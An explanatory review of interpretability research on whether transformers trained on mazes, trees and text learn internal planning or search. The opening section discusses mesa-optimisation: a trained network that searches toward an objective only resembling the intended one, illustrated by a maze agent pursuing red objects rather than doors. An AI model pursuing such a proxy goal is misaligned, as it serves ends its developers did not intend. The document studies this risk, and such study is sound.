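# Learned search and planning in transformers trained on graphs, mazes and text

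## What counts as planning inside a network, and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing present actions by using an internal representation of later actions or of the goal. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote planners by hand. A route-finder or chess program, for example, has explicit instructions to generate possible continuations, follow each of them some way, and keep one that reaches the goal. A neural network instead consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward. Without being given search instructions, some trained networks can solve mazes, find routes through graphs (sets of points joined by links), push boxes around a puzzle without trapping them, and write a line of verse that ends in a rhyme. Researchers have been looking inside such networks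 for anything that works like a plan.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, study search in networks partly because a network that searches might pursue an unintended objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search. Training is itself a search over parameters, and it might produce a network that also searches, with an objective that only resembles the training objective. For example, suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same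 reward there, so the agent might learn to look for red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate competently to the wrong place. This was theory in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard even to check whether a given network was an optimiser. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, so finding search in a network does not by itself show that the network has a goal worth worrying about.

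### One forward pass of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind today's chatbots. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in a maze task a token may stand for a square or a move. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, which in a language model means the earlier ones, and gives more weight to those that match what the current position is looking up. A small feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write this as a running sum:

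$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention added and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP added. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, experimenters can read it at any layer, remove one contribution or insert another. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run from input to output is one forward pass, and it produces one token. The new token is added to the input for the next pass.

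Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but only from lower layers to higher ones, so nothing layer 10 computes can reach layer 9. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, it has to happen in a higher layer. After the last layer, the network must emit a token, and only that token carries information back to the first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of elementary operations that fits between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, its upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the one-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. An elementary operation is something like a single addition, so a step of a plan would take many of them.

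Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide, for graphs of every size, whether a route joins two points. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that for graphs of bounded size, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points. In principle, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 are enough for 2.1 billion, or two extra layers each time the number of points doubles. This is possible because a network can work in parallel, joining all the two-step connections in a graph into four-step connections at once, then joining those into eight-step ones. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The paper's experiments on learnability used a different problem, recognizing regular languages.

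Writing out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, greatly loosens the limit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T if it writes T intermediate steps. Written planning is easy to observe, at least where the text reflects the computation. Latent planning is harder to observe because the network carries it out in its activations (the values it computes during a pass) and does not write it down.

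### Recurrence, and two kinds of training

A recurrent network keeps an internal state and feeds it back through the same layers with each new input, so later results can return to earlier layers without passing through text. Some designs repeat this several times per input, and each repetition is called a tick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare transformers and recurrent networks with L layers, T tokens and vectors of width D. The transformer's depth per token grows as L(log T + log D), and the recurrent network's as (L + T) log D. A longer input adds little depth to the transformer because it enters only through attention's sum over positions. In the recurrent network, every token can add another step that depends on earlier ones. Hubinger and colleagues had expected a similar difference to matter, because a network that can store intermediate results and continue computing has more room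 for search.

Language models and reinforcement learning agents are also trained differently. A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. At every position, the training text supplies the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing. In reinforcement learning, the network's actions change the environment, and a reward may arrive only many moves later. An agent that pushes a box into a corner must continue from that position. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) hypothesize that reinforcement learning therefore creates stronger pressure to plan, since teacher forcing replaces a language model's poor choices with the correct tokens before they can affect later predictions. They did not test this.

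The variety of the training tasks may count for as much. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each needing its own policy, and training has a total budget P of selection to spend, measured in bits (one bit halves the remaining possibilities). It costs f(x) to build a network that can itself do x bits of search when it runs. Training spreads the remainder over all N instances as ready-made tuning, so each instance benefits from

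$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$

When N, the number of instances, is small, the first term is large and tuned responses work better than search. As N grows, that term shrinks but x does not, because the network can apply all its search to the instance in front of it. The model assumes that the effort needed to build a searcher doesn't depend on N, and the researchers who proposed it acknowledge that it relies on several questionable simplifications. Even so, it explains why so many experiments use thousands of randomly generated mazes or puzzle levels.

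### One maze and four mechanisms

Suppose a network must get from S to G in a maze with two rows. The lower row has four squares, S, A, X and G from left to right. The upper row has three, with B above A, C above X and D above G. Walls separate X from both G and C, so X is a dead end and the only route is S, A, B, C, D, G. At A, the network can go right, towards G but into the dead end, or up, which starts the detour to G. At least four mechanisms could make it choose "up".

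The model may have seen this maze, or one just like it, in training and memorised the move for that layout. Testing it on new mazes would reveal this, and so would a small edit to the old one. If the wall between X and G is opened and the passage between D and G is closed, the correct move at A becomes "right", but a memorised answer would stay the same.

The network may instead apply a local heuristic, a rule that uses only nearby or superficial facts. "Move towards the goal" fails here, but "skip a passage if its first square has walls on the other three sides" works in every unseen maze whose dead ends are one square deep. Good performance on new mazes therefore doesn't rule out a local heuristic. A more useful test lengthens the dead ends, so that the closing wall lies beyond the squares the rule checks, and measures how accuracy falls as the required lookahead grows. Even then, a sharp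 fall shows only how far ahead the mechanism reaches, because a network that searches would also fail when the search needed more layers than it has.

A network can represent a map of the maze without using it to choose moves. The activations might represent that A connects to B, B to C and so on, including links far from the current square. Even if an experimenter finds all those links, the network may still be choosing its moves by the dead-end rule. To test whether the map matters, the experimenter has to edit it inside the network and leave the input alone. Suppose the edited activations represent an opening between X and G and a wall between D and G. If the move at A switches to "right", the choice depends on the map, though it could do so through a heuristic that uses the map near A.

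Search works through the map in steps, each depending on the one before. It might mark G, then D, C, B and A, or start from A, follow both branches and drop the one through X. In either case, marks should appear on successive squares at successive layers or ticks, and longer routes should need more layers or ticks. Erasing the mark on C just after it appears should spoil the choice at A, but erasing a mark on an irrelevant square should not. The other three mechanisms give no reason to expect this pattern. Real networks can mix mechanisms, using search for short distances and a rule of thumb for longer ones.

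### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for planning is that a future step can be decoded from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, and label each one with what the network later did. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label and test it on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that later layers use it, and a powerful probe may do the calculation itself. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used another check in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a recurrent agent in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained baseline probes on the raw picture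 of the board. If those do as well as probes on the activations, the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the network worked out the future step.

Hanna and Ameisen object to decoding on more basic grounds. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far ahead, even though counting in twos requires no plan. Dong and colleagues had reported in 2025 that probes on a language model's activations could predict attributes of its upcoming response, and had treated this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments, in which models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, a model from the original work, probes at the end of the prompt identified which of four common animals was coming with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the activations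 at that last position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually stayed. This is good evidence that the decoded information did not control the choice of animal. It does not show that no other information in the network did, because the earlier positions still held the opening of the first story, and a model could pick its animal from there. The other models responded to the swap less than Llama-3 8B did.

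That replacement is an instance of activation patching, the main way to get the second grade of evidence, that changing the representation changes the later step. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the activation carried something the network uses. Steering adds or suppresses a chosen direction in the residual stream. Researchers often find the direction by averaging activations over inputs that have a property and subtracting the average over inputs that lack it. Strong steering can produce the expected behaviour by disturbing several things at once, so a success establishes causal influence but not the mechanism. Researchers can also delete a representation and see what changes, but Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output does not prove the representation was unused, since the network may hold the same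 information elsewhere.

Hanna and Ameisen base their definition of latent planning on this kind of evidence but require more. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that t is not just the next token (forward planning). It must also cause the model to write a context that prepares for t (backward planning).

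The second condition, that the planned word shapes the words leading up to it, separates planning from merely representing a word early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it has read only as far as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would very likely have come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't shape it. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", the later word has shaped the earlier one. The third grade of evidence is that intervening on the planned word also changes the steps in between to suit the new word. Showing that those steps change is not enough, since a clumsy intervention will also scramble a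 sentence. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of language models for both conditions and found that the models met the first more readily than the second.

Neither condition requires search. A model that retrieves one rhyme from memory and then writes a line leading up to it would satisfy both without considering any alternatives. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, require their Sokoban agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. Probes provide evidence on the first requirement and interventions on the third. For the second, they watched decoded plans change and looked for cases in which the agent avoided or improved a bad plan, which gave qualitative evidence. So "this model plans" is a stronger claim about the Sokoban agent than about a language model that passes Hanna and Ameisen's test, because it also requires the agent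 to evaluate its plans, and that requirement is the hardest to establish by experiment.

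## Small transformers that solve mazes

In 2023 a group from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, began training small transformers on mazes in the hope of catching one in the act of searching. Their plan, set out by tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, takes its title from Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. A text transformer can't take in a drawing, so the group turned each maze into a list. The seven-square maze in the previous section, with its dead end at X, would read roughly like this:

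B–C ; A–X ; D–G ; S–A ; C–D ; A–B ; start S ; target G ; path S A B C D G

The list contains only open connections, in random order, so a wall is a missing connection. Each square is a single token that doesn't indicate the square's position on the grid. In training, the network receives the whole line and learns to predict the path one token at a time. In a test, it receives everything before the path and generates the rest, always choosing the most probable token. Nothing prevents it from generating a move through a wall.

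The only decision is at A, because the list connects A to both X and B. In this format, the dead-end rule from the previous section requires only counting and a check against the target. X is ruled out because it appears in the list only once and is not the target. If the dead end were two squares deep, X would appear twice, and the network would need another connection to establish that the passage closes.

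### A map that probes can read

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reported the group's first results in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. They studied two networks closely. One, nicknamed jirpy, had 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and trained on five million mazes with forks. The other, hallway, had six layers and about 1.2 million parameters. It trained only on mazes without forks, so it just had to follow a corridor.

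Most of the mazes came from randomised depth-first search, a procedure that carves a passage from square to square at random, backing up when it gets stuck, until it has connected every square. These mazes have no loops, so only one route joins any two squares. On unseen 6×6 mazes of this kind, jirpy produced exactly the right route 82.4% of the time and hallway did so 24.2% of the time. When the researchers opened some extra connections, which can create loops, jirpy scored 70.7%. That figure is a lower bound because alternative routes of equal length were counted as wrong. Hallway reached the target in 94.5% of the loop-free mazes, but only 37.5% of its routes avoided crossing walls.

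Jirpy made more mistakes on the first step than on later ones. It chose the first step correctly in 86.7% of mazes, but was right 98.0% of the time when tested on a random step of the route. On 7×7 mazes, its score for whole routes fell to 29.3%. It had trained only on mazes whose densely connected part fitted into a 6×6 area, so the longer input may explain the drop, rather than a limit on how far ahead it can look.

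To test whether jirpy represented the maze internally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear probe for every layer, square and direction. Each probe used a single vector, the residual stream at the last token before the path, to predict whether there was a wall. The probes worked best at layer 2, where their average accuracy was above 90%. Some of this accuracy is easy to get because the outer walls never change. In a fully connected, loop-free 6×6 maze, always guessing "wall" around the outside and "open" everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time. The probes did much better, and together they could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from one vector.

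During training, jirpy's accuracy on unseen mazes rose in sudden jumps, a pattern known as grokking, and the probes improved most sharply in the same periods. Hallway, which never had to choose between branches, formed no clear map. This suggests that the map helps in choosing a branch, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues called it "suggestive but incomplete evidence" of a causal role. In their wider sweep of networks, probes could not recover a linear map from some that solved mazes well.

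They also found "adjacency heads", attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that attended mostly to squares one legal step from the current position, ignoring neighbours on the other side of a wall. Such a head could help a network obey the walls. But the clearest example was in hallway, which had no map, so they did not connect the two findings into one mechanism. A later version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), described the evidence for these heads as preliminary.

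### Switching connections on and off

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same group, then showed that a model's internal map of the maze affects the route it produces. The paper studied two six-layer networks of about 19 million parameters each, named Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes. The important difference between them was how they encoded token positions. Stan learned a separate vector for each input position, while Terry used rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that their match depends on how far apart the tokens are.

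Each connection in the maze takes up four tokens (a square, a link symbol, the other square and a semicolon). In both networks, first-layer attention gathers the two squares into the semicolon's vector, where later layers can use the whole connection. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this, by attending from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places back. Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard, with one attending mainly to "white" squares and another to "black" ones. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so together these heads can collect both ends of any connection.

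Attention patterns show where information moves, but not which directions in the residual stream carry it. One obstacle is that a network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions, by letting the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to pull them apart. Spies and colleagues gave it the 512-number vectors that leave the first block of layers. It re-expresses each vector x as activations f over a larger set of units, here four times as many, and from those it builds a reconstruction x̂. In its usual form, training minimises

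$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. As a result, only a few units are active for any input, about 21 on average for Terry and 28 for Stan, and ideally each represents something recognisable. Replacing the original vectors with the reconstructions did not change the networks' behaviour, so the reconstructions had lost little of importance.

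Spies and colleagues next trained decision trees, simple classifiers made of yes-or-no tests, to find which units signalled each connection. In Terry, one unit was enough for almost every connection. Stan used two, a unit specific to the connection and a general one that responded at semicolons. They think earlier attempts to edit such maps with probe directions failed because, in a network like Stan, a probe's single direction mixes the two units, so changing it disturbs both.

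The units matched what the attention heads wrote. In Stan, the two sets of directions agreed closely after the researchers corrected for the general unit, but they chose the size of that correction to maximise the agreement. A patching test is better evidence. The researchers replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over mazes that lacked the connection, and the corresponding unit responded. In Stan, the affected units also followed the chessboard division. In Terry, the heads also affected the units, but with no clear pattern.

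In the map-editing test described in the previous section, the researchers switched a connection on by setting its unit, at every semicolon, to the highest value they had observed for it. They switched a connection off by setting its unit to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network's route fitted the altered maze. In one example, Terry received a maze with a wall between two squares. When the researchers activated the unit for the missing connection, Terry wrote a route through the wall.

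Activating worked better than suppressing. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The comparison is unfair for Stan because the removal tests began with mazes that it could not solve even before any intervention. These mazes had an extra connection, since removing a connection from the route in a loop-free maze would leave no route. Every removal failed in Stan. The experiment does not rule out another explanation for Terry's results. Setting the unit to zero at the semicolons leaves the connection's two squares in the prompt, where later layers could still read them.

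Stan failed on the longer lists of connections because of its positional encoding. In the group's sweep, only networks with rotary encodings had any success with more connections than they were trained on. When the researchers activated an additional connection inside Stan but kept the prompt at its usual length, the route changed accordingly in 35% of cases. Stan's later layers could therefore sometimes use a larger map than its first layer could extract from text.

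### Training on gaps in the route

Jirpy, Stan and Terry all learned by next-token prediction. Under teacher forcing, most of the tokens in a path are easy, because the correct route so far is already in the input and only one square continues it. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, tried an objective that removes this help. It is called MLM-U, for masked language modelling with a uniform masking rate. For each batch it draws a rate μ at random between 0 and 1, hides each square of the route with that probability, and trains the network to fill in the hidden squares from the visible ones:

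$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim U(0,1)}\log P(\text{hidden squares}\mid\text{maze, visible squares})$

For the small maze above, one training example might show only S, C and G, and the network would have to predict A, B and D. Another might hide the whole route. At test time the network still generates tokens from left to right, one at a time.

Nolte and colleagues trained networks of eight million parameters on 100,000 loop-free mazes for each grid size, and counted the percentage of unseen mazes in which the whole route was correct:

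| Training objective | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| MLM-U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

On a second set of mazes, with randomly placed walls and often several possible routes, an MLM-U network of the same size reached 85.5% accuracy at 30×30. In earlier work, a next-token network with 175 million parameters reached 19.3%, or 70.2% when its training text also included the steps of a conventional search program.

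The networks differed in architecture as well as training objective. The MLM-U networks had an encoder, which processes the maze and the visible squares, and a separate decoder, which predicts the rest. The next-token networks in the table had only a decoder. This favoured next-token training, which did worse on 10×10 mazes with the encoder-decoder architecture. The low next-token scores may partly reflect a shortage of examples. Those networks overfitted their 100,000 mazes, while jirpy was trained on five million and did far better on 6×6 grids than they did on 10×10.

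Predicting several steps ahead does not seem to be sufficient either. In one variant, Nolte and colleagues picked a point on the route and hid everything after it, so the network had to predict many steps ahead without seeing any later squares. On 10×10 mazes of the second kind, it got fewer than 4% of routes right, compared with 98.5% for ordinary MLM-U. Visible later squares may help because they break a long route into shorter gaps that are easier to learn, but nobody tested that.

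Nolte and colleagues did not look inside their networks, and one of their results gives reason to doubt that the networks learned a general maze-solving procedure. An MLM-U network trained on 20×20 mazes solved no 10×10 mazes, but it solved all of the same mazes when the researchers placed each one in the corner of a random 20×20 maze.

### Does anything search the map?

None of these three studies shows that a network searches. The map in jirpy, Stan and Terry is the prompt's list of connections in a more convenient form, and a network can build it without exploring any route. The editing experiments show that the later layers use the map, but those layers could be applying a rule about nearby squares. The group's later project proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, states the belief that solving mazes robustly requires some internal search, but leaves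 open whether such a search exists.

High accuracy on long routes doesn't settle the question either, because a maze with a long route can still be quick to solve. The 6×6 maze in the group's plan has a 23-move route, nearly twice jirpy's number of layers, but it has only four forks, and no wrong branch is more than four squares deep. Dead-end filling, a method explained in *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), would solve it in four rounds. Each round removes every square with a single opening, except the start and the target. These squares can't be on the route, and removing them may create new dead ends. Jirpy was about equally accurate on short and long routes, but so was a baseline that followed corridors and guessed at forks.

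More recent work has not filled the gap. *TACIT* (2026) examines a transformer that gradually turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. In all 20 samples, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same step, and the paper concludes that the network does not build the path sequentially. But the network could have searched in its activations before drawing anything, and some search methods, such as dead-end filling, reveal the whole route at once. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) is more cautious about a network that predicts perfectly in unseen mazes, and says that showing an interpretable map inside it would take probes, ablations or interventions. Large language models can also do well on mazes by working through them in text. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images by writing out and checking paths over thousands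 of tokens.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found both a map and the circuit that uses it in an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku, a simpler puzzle. The transformer organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, and individual neurons in its last layer detect when only one digit remains possible for a cell. This circuit applies a rule to the map without search. Nobody has identified the corresponding circuit in a maze transformer, and it might be just as simple.

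The group's printed maze would be a good place to look for it. After three moves, the route reaches a fork. The wrong branch starts next to the target, separated from it by a wall, and dead-ends after three squares. The correct branch leads away from the target and takes another 20 moves to reach it. Dead-end filling would eliminate the wrong branch in three rounds. A search that worked back from the target one square per layer would need 20 layers to reach the fork, more than any of these three networks has. Path merging joins stretches of route in parallel, so it could cover the distance in five rounds by doubling the length of the stretches each time. Later work has looked for this procedure in graph-searching transformers. Each procedure would mark different squares in a different order, and researchers could look for that order by training probes at every layer.

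Spies and colleagues' method could then test whether the marks matter. Switching on a connection between the end of the dead end and the target would cut the remaining route from 20 moves to four, and a network that looks that far ahead should change its choice at the fork. Their published aggregate success rates don't show how success varied with the distance between the fork and the edited connection. The next step would be to interrupt the computation. If the network fills dead ends, erasing the mark on the branch's middle square just after it appears should make the branch look open again. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) made a comparable check on a transformer trained by reward in grids and branching mazes. It measured how much the stored steps between the current position and the goal contributed to each decision, and found a pattern inconsistent with path planning.

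The original plan also proposed replacing the network's internal representation of the target to see whether the network heads for the new target. In an open grid, a network following a rule such as "move towards the target" would pass this test, so the new target would have to lie behind a deep dead end, where the square that looks closest is the wrong one to enter.

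## A transformer that finds paths in trees by working back from the goal

The maze studies found a map inside their networks, but no procedure for exploring it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traced such a procedure in a small network that finds paths through trees. A tree is a graph that branches out from one node, the root, and whose branches never rejoin. The study used binary trees, in which a node has at most two children, with 16 nodes each. The goal was always a leaf, which is a node with no children. The prompt listed the tree's 15 edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network had to write the path from the root to the goal.

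A smaller tree of seven nodes would look roughly like this:

C→G , B→C , A→B , A→Y , R→A , R→X | goal G : root R

The answer is A, B, C, G. The first token is the hard part, because R leads to both A and X, and neither edge includes G. To choose A, the network has to connect it to G through B and C in a single forward pass.

The network had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. It learned to predict the next node of the path by training on 150,000 trees, each with its edges in random order. Brinkmann and colleagues report that it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The number of possible trees is so much larger than 150,000 that memorisation can't explain this accuracy.

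Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment and found two faults in the published code. The code scored single tokens, although the original paper describes a score for whole paths. It also attached the nodes off the main path in numerical order, so on those side branches a child always had a higher number than its parent, which a network could exploit. After they corrected both faults, their model still got 99.9% of whole paths right. They say their experiments confirmed the original findings.

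### Climbing one edge per layer

As in the maze networks Stan and Terry, the first layer's attention gathers each edge into one vector. In this model, that vector is at the edge's second token. A probe trained to read the whole edge from that position had an F1 score of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. The layer's single head also copies the goal to the last position in the sequence, where the network predicts the next node.

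The heads in the later layers then move up the tree. Each locates the edge whose lower end is the most recently found node and copies that edge's upper end to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They resemble the induction heads of language models, which respond to a repeated token by retrieving whatever followed it the first time, but deduction heads retrieve what came before.

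In the seven-node tree, the first forward pass would go like this:

| Layer | What the head retrieves for the last position | Chain held there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, G | G |
| 2 | C, from the edge C→G | C, G |
| 3 | B, from B→C | B, C, G |
| 4 | A, from A→B | A, B, C, G |
| 5 | R, from R→A | R, A, B, C, G |
| 6 | nothing further up | R, A, B, C, G |

The chain has reached the current node, R, and the node just below R is the correct move, A. The chain never passes through X or Y. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the root is four edges from the goal, as here, the head in the sixth layer stops acting as a deduction head. It is less clear how the network detects that it has climbed far enough. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of a similar model, suggested that the MLPs detect this, but did not test it.

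After the network writes A, the next forward pass copies G to the new last position and climbs the tree again, this time stopping at A. So on this account, the network recomputes the rest of the route for every token.

### Paths longer than five edges

Because the first layer is occupied, a network of L layers can climb L − 1 edges, or five in this case. For longer training paths, some of which had 15 edges, the network runs the same climb at several positions at once and joins the results.

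The extra climbs take place at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, positions that the network can use as scratch space, such as commas or the first token of an edge whose content has already been copied elsewhere. At each register token, the network climbs from some node in the tree, called a subgoal. The subgoal can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes later in the prompt and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It depends mostly on the register token's position. At position 36, for example, the climb usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared.

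Suppose the path has nine edges, with nodes numbered from 0 at the root to 9 at the goal. After four layers, the last position holds the chain 6, 7, 8, 9. If one register token started at node 6, that token now holds 3, 4, 5, 6. The two chains share node 6, so copying the register token's chain to the last position extends the route to node 3 in one step. Another register token that started at node 3 could supply the rest. The model joins chains mainly in the last two layers, and this works only if the subgoals, the nodes where the register tokens start, happen to be placed so that the chains overlap.

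Brinkmann and colleagues call this joining "path merging", a name later also used for the doubling procedure mentioned in the previous section. They did not work out which circuit in their network does the joining. Maltoni and Ferrara also looked at the question and list it as unexplained.

When the chains don't connect, the network falls back on a rule about the nodes just ahead. The heads in the last two layers don't count the edges that leave the current node. Every other edge raises the score of its upper node and lowers the score of its lower node, and nodes already on the path also lose points. If each edge counts equally, then at R in the small tree A gains two points (from A→B and A→Y), Y and G lose one each, and X, B and C have no net change. A has the highest score, even though the rule doesn't use the goal. Like the dead-end rule for mazes, it favors a child that has children of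 its own over a leaf, so it would help little if X also had children. It works best on long paths, because they use up most of the 16 nodes and leave few for side branches.

A transformer can climb more than one edge per layer. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer followed chains of three facts perfectly, whereas climbing one link per layer after the first would have taken it only two links. Its accuracy fell to 46.1% on chains of four and 25.1% on chains of five. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which every layer after the second doubles the lookahead. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that six layers would be enough for a path of 15 edges if each layer doubled the reach. Brinkmann and colleagues' network did not learn this doubling, which would have removed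 the need for lucky subgoals or a fallback.

### How much of the behaviour the account explains

The main test of the climb was causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching in which the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. According to the hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ supplies the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore took pairs of trees that had the same node in that place but differed elsewhere, and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

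$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$

Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, for the altered network, uniform guessing and the original network. A result of 1 means the swap did not change the loss, and 0 means the altered network did no better than uniform guessing.

For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100% for every head. This is strong evidence, because a head that also carried other useful information about its tree would have failed the test. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly passed, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads must do something else on long paths, which led the researchers to the register tokens and the fallback rule.

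The evidence for the register tokens is good but less exact. A probe could read the expected partial paths from them after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 92.8%. Brinkmann and colleagues had predicted these paths from the network's attention patterns, so the probe confirms that the information arrived where attention seemed to send it. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with activations from another tree, at nodes where the network had to choose between children. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. But the network did not depend on the partial paths alone, and the researchers attribute part of its remaining performance to the fallback rule.

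For that rule, probes could almost perfectly identify the current node's children and whether they were leaves after layer 6, but did poorly before layer 5. In a final scrubbing test, the researchers kept what the last two heads took from the edges and the register tokens, and swapped the rest. The network kept most of its performance at all path lengths, which shows that little else in those heads matters. The test doesn't measure how much the joined paths and the fallback rule each contribute, and no published figure does either.

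These findings apply to one network and only to edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root, although the network trained on shuffled lists. In *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, their summary of the work, the researchers say that the opposite order lets the network climb from all 15 edges at once, because each edge can then attend back to the one above it. They also suspect that having a single head per layer forced the network into a mechanism that was easier to interpret. They trained several other networks of the same design and guessed from their attention patterns that these had learned similar but not identical mechanisms.

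### Why trees are easy

Working back from the goal requires no choices, because each node in a tree has only one parent. A network that started from the root would have to choose between two children at every fork, and might follow a branch for many edges before reaching the wrong leaf. Tracing back from the goal also works in star graphs, where the path from the tip of a branch leads straight to the centre.

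Maltoni and Ferrara measured how much the direction matters. Their two-layer network without MLPs reached 54% accuracy after 50 epochs when trained to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two epochs when trained to write the same path from leaf to root. From leaf to root, each new token is the parent of the previous one, so the network needs only one lookup per forward pass, and the last token it wrote marks its current position in the tree.

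Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can write the path from goal to root with a single attention head. With two heads, it can also produce the path from root to goal, provided it first writes the backward path and then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the network is writing the backward path or the forward one. Training by gradient descent finds both solutions. So Brinkmann and colleagues' network needed its depth because it had to output only the forward path, which meant working back from the goal to the root before writing its first token.

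It is a little surprising that ordinary next-token training produced this mechanism, since it did so badly on Nolte and colleagues' larger mazes. Maltoni and Ferrara think it worked because a path supplies easy examples along with hard ones. The last tokens of a path are close to the goal and need only a short climb, and early in training their network predicted those much better than the first ones. It could then extend the same mechanism upwards. When they removed these easier steps by training a network to answer only whether the goal could be reached from the root, accuracy stayed at 50–60%, not far above guessing. With the biased trees from the original code, it had reached 80–90%, apparently by exploiting the numbering.

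### Is it search?

Sheshadri and colleagues used "search or planning" to mean any iterative procedure for deciding which action to take to achieve a goal. The climb fits this definition because it starts from whichever leaf is named in the prompt, proceeds in steps that each depend on the one before, and determines the move. It also shows a layer-by-layer pattern that nobody has found in the maze networks.

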